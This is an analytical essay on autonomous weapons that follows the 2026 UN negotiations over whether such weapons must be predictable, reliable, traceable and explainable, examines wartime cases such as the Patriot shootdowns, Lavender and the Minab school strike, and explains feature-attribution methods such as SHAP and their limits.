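Those two reasons are quite different. If an explanation is unnecessary, as it may be for a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles, a weaker rule does little harm. If an explanation is impossible, someone who accepts the moral premise would keep the weapon out of decisions to kill rather than lower the standard until the weapon could meet it. France did not say which weapons it had in mind. Its statement lends some support to the factual premise, because a government with advanced armed forces acknowledged in an official meeting that full explanations may be impossible.

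Turkey worried that without the word "adequately", readers might take the clause to demand a guarantee of predictability, which nobody can give for any complex system, whether or not a human operates it. Australia, Singapore and Japan also asked for a qualifier, according to the afternoon's United Nations transcript. Australia's delegate said that part of the difficulty came from borrowing terms that have separate technical meanings, and that a system needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects lawful. By that standard, the drone might be predictable enough to use over an empty desert but not over the road to the village, and someone would have to judge whether it was before launching it.

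On this point the two groups differed only over the word "adequately", which is as open to interpretation as "appropriate" in the American, NATO and British texts. The clause's supporters could have accepted it. Pakistan said the next day that it was open to any qualifier and was not seeking absolute predictability. Norway thought nobody reading the clause in good faith would find a demand for certainty in it, but was willing to consider the extra word.

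Turkey also wanted to soften the draft's paragraph on individual accountability, because it considered the law unsettled on who bears criminal responsibility when a weapon attacks without human intervention. In den Bosch replied that this uncertainty was why the draft contained terms such as traceability. His argument was stronger, because doubt about who is to blame for a death is a reason to keep more records of how it happened.

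The United Kingdom proposed keeping "explainable" and dropping "traceable". Its delegate said that, in technical usage, tracing an AI system means reconstructing its life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and generally does not mean following a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. On this view, traceability adds little to explainability, and the clause should require that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using it. This resembles Britain's own principle, which also covers outputs.

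The British delegate described the technical usage fairly, but a system can have either property without the other. The drone could log every picture and every score, and its engineers could still be unable to explain any of the scores. A munition that follows a one-sentence rule is easy to explain, but if it keeps no log, investigators may never learn what set it off. Dropping "traceable" would have removed the word that covers logging.

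### Objections to the clause itself

The United States objected on legal grounds that no norm of IHL requires people to understand a weapon in the abstract, so any recommendation about understanding should serve the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. It proposed instead that states ensure people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects by testing it to assess its reliability. Its proposal kept only "reliability" from the four words. In effect, the United States was arguing that a good test record is enough.

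The American statement describes existing law correctly. But the ICRC and Ireland answered that the group's job was to add to existing law as well as restate it, and they pointed to the CCW's own amended protocol on mines and booby traps. One article of that protocol restates general rules for all weapons, and the next four impose specific restrictions on mines and similar devices. Ireland added that the protocol also contains technical design specifications, which nobody could derive from the general rules. Norway observed that the disputed paragraph was expressly non-binding. The absence of a rule from IHL is therefore a weak objection to recommending one. Evidence that the recommendation would make weapons worse, or burden armies without protecting anyone, would have been a more serious objection, but the American delegation offered none in these sessions.

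Russia, India and the United Arab Emirates complained mainly about definitions. Russia said it was unclear what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them, and it offered to help define them. India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable", but objected that traceability and explainability are not terms of IHL and that nobody really knows what they would require of a weapon's designers. The Emirates said predictability also lacks an agreed definition, although in the same statement they called an appropriate level of it very important.

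This complaint has some merit, since even the ICRC and Article 36 differ over what people should be able to explain. But states have worked since 1977 with a ban on "excessive" harm to civilians that does not define "excessive". A delegate from Nottingham University also proposed definitions of "traceability" and "explainability" on Thursday, according to that day's United Nations transcript. Traceability would mean recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Explainability would mean understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use. The second definition is so broad that the drone's engineers might claim to meet it already, since they understand what an output of 0.91 is. It might have reassured India, but campaigners would have had reason to dislike it.

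Israel also found the standards unclear, but its more substantial objection was to requiring predictable effects. It argued that IHL requires attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information reasonably available to them. A weapon is not unlawful, in Israel's view, because its effects surprise the attacker, since surprises are common in battle. This is a fair criticism of a demand for certainty, but Israel's own wording, "sufficiently predictable", would have dealt with it. Israel wanted that wording to cover only how a weapon operates. It also asked the group to delete "anticipated" from the ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited.

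That second request bears on a suggestion from Utrecht University, which also spoke for an Asia-Pacific law institute. Its delegate argued that states could drop the clause and keep most of its substance, because other paragraphs already covered it. The ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects covered predictability, and the paragraphs on testing and bias covered reliability. Explainability was covered more loosely, by the requirements that people be able to understand a weapon's use and effects. Traceability was covered least, so Utrecht proposed a new sentence saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that allow them to review how a weapon functioned. This was better drafting than the clause it would have replaced, because engineers can build a log but would need "traceable" defined. But if the group had also accepted Israel's deletion, the draft would have lost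 the text Utrecht relied on to cover predictability.

China objected mainly because it wanted to respect each country's jurisdiction, national circumstances and military context, and to avoid interference in domestic affairs, so no definition would have resolved its objection.

### What survived

On Thursday, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft without "explainable". He had restored "adequately" before "reliable" and kept "predictable" and "traceable". "Traceable" stayed in longer than "explainable", which is a little surprising because it had drawn much the same objections and Britain had also objected to it. Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the loss of "explainable".

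The concession did not satisfy the opponents. The United States now preferred to delete the whole clause, but said it would work with the concepts if the group accepted that this would take much more effort. Israel supported deletion, a day after offering wording of its own. Turkey noticed that "adequately" no longer applied to "predictable" and asked for a qualifier there too. Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with IHL, for instance in assessing harm to civilians, without being able to predict a weapon's effects. Six more delegations were waiting to speak when in den Bosch put the clause aside. Most of the remaining bargaining took place in informal meetings, which have no public transcript.

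On Friday evening he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight and still end officially on the planned day. The group's report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version contains none of the four words. It also no longer refers to design and development or to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

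In den Bosch described the adopted report to a preparatory committee the following week, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict. He said it also contains measures to reduce risk, which depend on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". He used none of the four words in his summary, which is consistent with what Human Rights Watch reported.

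If the chair was following the text closely, the surviving wording is weaker than December's. The December draft asked states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood", which requires somebody to actually understand them. The surviving phrase, "can be understood", requires only that understanding be possible, even if the only person capable of it works for the manufacturer and has no contact with the commander. Both versions mainly require understanding of what the weapon does, so the drone could meet either standard on a well-tested road while its network remained completely opaque. The reference to anticipated effects therefore preserves the substance of predictability, but nothing in the chair's account would oblige anyone to explain why the van scored 0.91.

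According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey said before the report's adoption that the elements create no new legal obligations, and that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

### The November conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November and had to decide what to do next. Austria had told the preparatory committee that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing, and had called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia had said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that the weapons could bring considerable humanitarian advantages, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Britain wanted a new mandate that preserved the September consensus, and China wanted one that everybody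 could accept.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that these divisions persisted in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing IHL governs these weapons.

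In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. Stop Killer Robots gave a higher figure in November in the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the same 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. That is a looser test, so the counts of 76 and 98 may not measure quite the same thing. Under the consensus rule, neither level of support was enough to secure a mandate.

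The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and said it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

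Thöni's description is defensible, since the group's task has moved from listing elements to drafting an agreement. But a state that opposes binding rules loses nothing by taking part, because it can weaken the draft for two years and then insist that the result be voluntary. Even if everyone agreed on a protocol at the end of 2028, it would bind only the states that joined it, and it could not take effect until six months after the twentieth state joined.

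The four words could return in the new draft. Ireland and Norway always described the September elements as a starting point, and the December draft shows that the words can disappear and come back within months. Opponents of the words can reply that the group considered them at length and adopted a report without them.

### What the record shows about beliefs

Diplomats speak on instructions, so their public statements show what their governments were prepared to accept that day. The statements are much weaker evidence of the governments' reasons. A government might call a rule unclear because it really finds it unclear, or because it expects the rule to constrain its weapons.

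The final consensus report omits the word "reliable", apparently because it stood in the same clause as three words that some states disliked. On 2 September no delegation asked to remove "reliable" by itself, and the United States used the idea in its own replacement text. The omission therefore doesn't show that governments are indifferent to whether their weapons work.

Agreement among states can also be misleading. All the delegations that discussed responsibility accepted that it cannot pass to machines, which is close to part of the moral premise. But a state can accept this principle without giving anything up, because the principle doesn't specify which human must know what. Turkey supported it and, in the same speech, asked for weaker wording in the paragraph on holding individuals to account.

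In the talks, the United States has resisted terms that appear in its own rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons contains the phrase "explainable by relevant personnel", and the NATO principles, which cover the United States and Turkey, name both explainability and traceability. The American government therefore cannot think the words are meaningless. It more likely resists them because it does not want other governments to judge whether its weapons meet such a standard. Its two positions are compatible because a government can revise its own directive in a few months but would need everyone's consent to revise a protocol.

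A state's response to an offer is also informative, though less so. Russia asked for definitions on Wednesday. Nottingham University supplied some on Thursday, but Russia did not mention them when it spoke about the same paragraph later that afternoon. It may have discussed them in the informal meetings. Israel's move from "sufficiently predictable" to deleting the clause looks more like ordinary bargaining, because once the United States had proposed deletion, Israel had little reason to settle for improving the clause.

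Some governments stated their interests openly. Turkey wanted to protect source code and training data, and the United Arab Emirates wanted to protect sensitive technology and intellectual property. These statements are easier to accept as sincere than complaints about vocabulary, because the governments said what they stood to lose.

The supporters also have interests. Ireland and New Zealand have small armed forces and give up little by restricting weapons that larger powers are more likely to build. Pakistan may hope to limit what a richer neighbour can deploy. These interests make the number of states behind the four words weak evidence that the words are right, though they do not make Pakistan's argument about human judgement any worse.

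Ukraine's support for keeping the clause is more revealing, because it is fighting a war in which both sides depend heavily on drones, and a strict rule could harm it badly. Its delegate said that any responsible user of such weapons, and anyone responsible in the chain of command, must want them to be predictable and reliable, and he called the wording common sense. He did not mention explainability or traceability.

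## What the record of systems used in war shows

Armed forces have used automated targeting for decades and have sometimes killed people unintentionally with it. These deaths support the objection to opaque algorithms only if opacity helped cause them. A rushed crew, an outdated database or too permissive a threshold for identifying targets could lead to the same deaths even if anyone could read the software.

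### Two friendly aircraft

Patriot is a ground-based American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies them with rules that engineers wrote by hand. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March when the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the computer's classification rule used how an object flew and whether it answered a friend-or-foe signal. The rule was very broad because engineers had based it on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide,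 not on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado fit the rule when it began its descent. Its friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little information about the wider airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

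About ten days later, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The most detailed public account is *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He writes that after the Tornado was lost, commanders kept their launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

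US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave a slightly different official account, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. In its summary, Central Command said the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, but did not explain how operators mistook a plane for a faster missile. Hawley's account is probably better, because he studied documents from the inquiries and interviewed people who knew the system, but outsiders cannot check it against the classified reports.

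### Rules the crews could not follow

People could know why Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile, because engineers had written the rule it used. The Army also had reason to distrust that rule. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had revealed problems with misclassified targets. Developers did not fully fix these problems, and nobody covered them in the crews' training. Instead, the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that crews with so little training should not have been operating such a lethal system.

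Patriot was therefore opaque to its crews because they lacked training and time, and interpretability research would have had nothing to discover. The crews did not know when the weapon fails, which is the knowledge Wood thinks soldiers need most. The case supports his view of what soldiers should know, but it counts against his assumption that armies will test their weapons in good faith and teach soldiers the results.

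It might have helped a little if the display had shown that the classification depended partly on the Tornado sending no identification signal, since someone might then have thought of a broken transponder. But the crew would have had only a minute to think of it, and their training had discouraged doubt.

Patriot's record against real missiles was excellent. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight certain successes and one probable one. But the crews worked among about 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone eventually. The board thought that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly, and it recommended more control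 by operators.

Such control is difficult when events move fast. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, describes a dilemma from the theory of "normal accidents". Small mishaps in tightly connected systems escalate quickly, so central authorities need to be in charge, but problems in complex systems need people on the spot who understand how they work. The F/A-18 was lost in roughly this way, after an officer at battalion headquarters gave an order whose effect depended on a setting at the batteries that he either did not know or had forgotten.

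The opacity that mattered here was the difficulty of predicting what the system would do next. In the Tornado's case, the operators' ignorance of the rule's faults contributed, but the rule's breadth, the silent transponder and the missing communications seem to have contributed at least as much.

Friendly fire occurred over Kuwait again in March 2026, when Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members survived. New Lines' *Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* links the incident to automation. But CENTCOM's official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued the day after the incident, gives no cause, so the incident is not yet evidence about software.

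### Lavender and the sample of several hundred

Lavender is Israeli software that reportedly scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, describes its use in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. The account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

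Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) identifies "positive unlabeled learning" as the likely method. Engineers give a model the records of some people the army already suspects and of many others about whom it knows nothing, and the model looks for people in the second group who resemble the suspects. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests features such a system could use, including being in a chat group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

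According to the officers, about two weeks into the war staff checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on the software's lists without checking why it had flagged anyone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

This practice applied the argument from tested reliability, and some of the officers defended it. One, whom Abraham calls B., trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point is serious, because grief is a bad state in which to choose targets. But the army apparently used the sample to justify much more than it could support.

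Staff sampled people whom the software had already flagged, so the 10 per cent is a direct estimate of how much of the list was wrong and needs no adjustment for the rarity of militants. On a list of 37,000, that would be about 3,700 people flagged by mistake. But the estimate applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold, and that the software then sometimes flagged police officers and civil defence workers. The longer list produced by a lower threshold would need its own sample, and its share of mistakes would almost certainly be higher.

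Affiliation with Hamas is also a poor test of whether someone is a lawful target, because Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data for "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct results.

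### The reasons that officers could have checked

A Washington Post investigation published in December 2024 drew on more than a dozen sources, many of them anonymous. They said an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information that had led to it, but senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew which it was.

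It is unclear exactly what the double-click displayed. If it listed a man's calls and chat groups, an analyst had evidence about him that she could judge, even if nobody could say how the model had weighed it. Such evidence is the kind of reason the law on precautions requires. The Post's sources said the army had previously required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, reduced this to one when the war began, and in some cases attacked with none.

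The reported figures suggest that the army chose to limit checks to 20 seconds a name. About 300 soldiers staffed the centre that produced targets, and they took between three minutes and five hours to vet each one. If they had divided the 37,000 names between them, they would have finished in a little over six hours at three minutes a name, or in about ten 12-hour shifts at an hour a name. The real delay would have been longer because the same soldiers had other targets to vet, but the army still had time for longer checks.

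An explanation could have exposed some of the mistakes. B. said that the software often marked the wrong person when a militant had given his phone to a son or brother. An officer who learned that the score depended on that phone could have checked who was carrying it. But an officer with 20 seconds and instructions to listen for a male voice would not have read the explanation.

Other decisions did not depend on how the software reached its scores. Two of Abraham's sources said that the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The officers also said that it preferred to bomb suspects at home, usually at night, when their families were there. Under these policies, the army would have bombed the same houses even if Lavender had been completely transparent. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (September 2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock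 and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found Lavender in breach of the laws of war. If the officers' accounts are accurate, people built much of the civilian harm into the system when they set the rules for using it.

### What Israel denies

The Israeli army rejects most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it used no AI system to predict whether a person was a terrorist. It added that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders assessed the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

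The army's denial that it uses any prediction is hard to accept. According to Human Rights Watch, Unit 8200's head of AI and data science presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" in February 2023, and the organisation believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The army's statement about independent checks is harder to dismiss, because its directives may have required checks that soldiers skipped. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

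The evidence that a scoring tool existed is therefore strong. The evidence that officers cut back their checks is fairly good, because two investigations reported it, although their anonymous sources may overlap. The figures of 37,000 people, 10 per cent and 20 seconds are less well supported, since each depends on a few people whom outsiders cannot question. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts.

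Israel has been more open about the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the software produced 100 a day. In November 2023 the army announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, according to the Post.

Accounts differ on whether the system's users could see its reasons for choosing a target. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, refers to a reported lack of output explaining those choices, but the Post's description of analysts opening the underlying information suggests otherwise. The RUSI paper also doubts that any army would give software without such explanations a broad role in combat. A later RUSI article, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, concedes that the reporting on Lavender challenged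 many assumptions, and judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

The reason for attacking some buildings was apparently known. Human Rights Watch cites intelligence analysts who told journalists that the army attacked civilian structures, called "power targets", so that shocked residents would put pressure on Hamas. If so, the fault lay in a category that people had chosen, and explaining the software's output would only have confirmed that a building belonged to it.

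Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. This plausibly explains how a score could protect the officers who used it, but the score need not be opaque. A file with a readable reason could protect them in the same way if nobody had to check whether the reason was true.

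### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an American command and intelligence platform that uses AI. That is about one target every 86 seconds. We cannot tell from this rate how long anyone considered each target, because planners may have prepared many of them months earlier and large staffs can work in parallel. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

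On that first day, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The newsletter's headline overstates AI's role, because the officials named overreliance on AI as one cause along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also describes the military's record of the site as out of date. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds the findings of a UN mission and the opinion of David Petraeus, a retired American general.

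| Claim | Who makes it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An American strike killed more than 150 people at the school | UN mission and press investigations | Well supported, though Washington had not formally accepted responsibility by September |
| The intelligence on the site was out of date | Officials cited by Bloomberg | Probable, but the review is unpublished |
| Maven recommended the site as a target | Bloomberg | Alleged |
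| Staff relied too much on AI | Officials cited by Bloomberg | Alleged |
| A human made the final decision | Petraeus | His belief |

If these accounts are right, the reason for the attack was easy to state but false. If Maven did recommend the site because an old record still described it as military, a perfect explanation of the recommendation would have cited that record, and a busy officer might have found it convincing. Traceability would have been more useful than an explanation of the network, because it would have shown her the date of the last satellite picture and made somebody responsible for looking at a new one.

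Poor data and too few people to check it therefore seem to explain the deaths better than opacity does. But outsiders do not know what the staff saw on their screens. If Maven combined several sources into one recommendation without showing that it depended on an old record, opacity also contributed to the deaths.

US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). More software could help if it compares records with recent pictures, but it would help little if it consulted the same neglected database.

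### Guidance for the last few hundred metres

A Ukrainian drone developer told Military Times that the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). Ukraine's best-known use of AI in weapons is terminal guidance, which is quite different from Maven. A pilot flies a small drone by radio, finds a vehicle on the video feed and locks on to it. Software then follows the vehicle from frame to frame and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link.

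The pilot has seen the target and has a reason for attacking it that doesn't depend on the software. Even if the tracking network is opaque, the moral premise is satisfied as long as the drone hits what the pilot chose. But the tracker might lose a truck in smoke and follow the bakery van beside it when the pilot can no longer intervene. The pilot therefore needs to know when the tracker tends to fail, and he could learn this from good tests.

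Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, which explains why armies want it. The figure does not measure how often a drone hits something the pilot did not choose, and neither side appears to have published an inquiry into such a mistake. Some developers are also working on drones that find their own targets, so a pilot could no longer give the reason for choosing a target. There is too little public evidence about the use of these drones to say whether opacity has caused any deaths.

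### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a 2026 dispute, Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its language model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In a statement on 26 February, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading AI models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the weapons would need oversight and safeguards that did not exist. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

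These reasons mostly concern reliability. Amodei's objection would no longer apply if better models passed demanding tests and the safeguards existed, but Asaro's still would. Opacity may still be part of the problem, since it makes failures harder to predict. Amodei had published an essay in 2025 urging faster progress in interpretability, but his case against autonomous weapons did not depend on interpretability.

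The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in weapons that operated without human involvement, but had to be free to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its January strategy had also opposed restrictions imposed by suppliers. The two sides disagreed mainly about who was entitled to decide whether Claude should run a weapon, and less about whether it should do so now. When Anthropic did not give way, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work.

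Courts have so far reached different results under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Neither decision settles whether Claude is reliable enough for weapons.

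The appeals ruling involves opacity as a problem for the buyer. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. If a defence ministry could read a model's weights as easily as a page of rules, it could check for hidden influence before using the model. Nobody can do this yet, so a ministry has to trust its supplier, and the Pentagon evidently did not trust Anthropic.

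### Secrecy and the missing evidence

The Patriot shootdowns are much better documented than the other cases, partly because the victims were allies. British and American investigators exchanged information about the Tornado, and the British inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries. But the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, and its full report is classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18.

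Families in Gaza and Minab have had no comparable inquiry. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where Israel used its targeting tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. The Post noted that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Honest witnesses therefore have good reason to stay anonymous, which makes it harder for readers to identify dishonest ones. More people have now come forward. *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter*, published by the advocacy site Refusenik on 5 December 2026, reported that 24 Israeli intelligence personnel had spoken for a documentary called *NAZA*, and that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was demanding criminal indictments.

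Secrecy also makes it hard to tell why a system is opaque. Human Rights Watch describes Lavender's workings as "technically impossible to scrutinize", but it has never had access to Lavender. The army's engineers may be unable to explain the scores, or they may understand a good deal about them and be forbidden to share it. Interpretability research could help only if the engineers can't explain the scores.

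No public inquiry appears to have traced a death in war to a learned model's output that nobody could explain. This is only weak evidence that no such death has occurred, because investigators would need complete records of the strike and an explanation method they had good reason to trust to find one.

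## Methods that explain a single output

Investigators who had the stored picture of the bakery van could explain the drone's output of 0.91 within minutes, using free software that is easy to find. Establishing whether the explanation was true would be harder, because different methods often give different explanations of the same output, and researchers still disagree about how to tell which one describes what the network did.

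### Heat maps and simple stand-ins

A heat map colours the pixels that most influenced a score. The simplest kind uses each pixel's gradient, which is how fast the score for "military truck" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels with the largest effects red. Gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes. If the network is almost certain of its answer, making a gun mount slightly fainter may hardly affect the score, even though removing the mount would. A method called Integrated Gradients addresses this problem by starting with a black picture, fading in the real one step by step and adding up the gradients at each step.

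Grad-CAM shows which regions of a picture influenced the score. The last layers of many image networks produce small grids of numbers, some only seven cells wide, and each grid responds to some pattern in the picture. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its influence on the score, adds the grids together and stretches the result over the picture. Because the grids are small, the resulting map is coarse. It might highlight the back of the van without showing whether the canvas or the number plate mattered.

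Occlusion needs no access to the network's weights. Software covers part of the picture with a grey square, runs the network again, records how far the score drops, then moves the square and repeats.

Local approximation uses a simple model to imitate the network's behaviour on one picture and close variants of it. In the best-known version, LIME, software divides the picture into patches, hides random selections of them and runs the network on many altered copies. It then fits a formula that gives each patch a fixed number of points, perhaps 0.4 for the van's canvas and 0.2 for its muddy wheels. The formula describes the network's behaviour only around this picture, so it can't be relied on for another van.

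Even an accurate heat map doesn't show how the network used the patches it marks as important. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. If a map highlights the van's canvas, the network may have counted the canvas as evidence of an army truck, or as evidence of a civilian truck that was outweighed by other cues.

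### Sharing out a score

Shapley values assign each cue a share of a model's score. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the calculation in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among members who contributed unequally. A popular method called SHAP applies the calculation to machine learning.

Suppose another drone also has a thermal camera. Its network gives a vehicle a score of 0.1 with neither a gun barrel nor engine heat, 0.5 with the barrel alone, 0.3 with the heat alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the barrel first raises the score by 0.4, and adding it after the heat raises it by 0.6. The average of these two increases, 0.5, is the barrel's Shapley value. Heat raises the score by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes after the barrel, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

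These numbers leave out how the cues work together. Separately, the barrel adds 0.4 and the heat adds 0.2, which makes 0.6. The other 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the calculation simply gives half of it to each. A very different network can therefore have the same Shapley values:

| | Neither cue | Barrel only | Heat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
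| Network B | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.9 |

In both networks, the barrel has a Shapley value of 0.5 and the heat has a value of 0.3. Suppose each network then sees a plumber's parked van with a cold engine and a drainpipe on the roof, and responds to the pipe as it would to a barrel. Network A scores the van 0.5, so the drone flies on. Network B scores it 0.88, above the threshold of 0.85, so the drone attacks. An officer who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell whether the drone will attack the van.

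Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other method whose numbers add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and which treats cues separately whenever the model does. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who has only these numbers cannot in general do better than guess whether strengthening a cue would raise or lower the score, or whether changing it would matter.

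The theorem shows only what can go wrong, so they also ran experiments to see what usually happens, training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but on all three image datasets every method tried was close to guessing. The image results are a little less damning than they sound, because the tests concerned single pixels. An officer would ask about a whole gun barrel, and the methods may do better there.

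SHAP also involves some choices that its users rarely see. Two cues require four versions of the picture, but 20 would require more than a million, so the software uses only a sample. To remove the barrel from the picture, it could fill the gap with grey, a blur or a patch of sky, and each may produce a different score.

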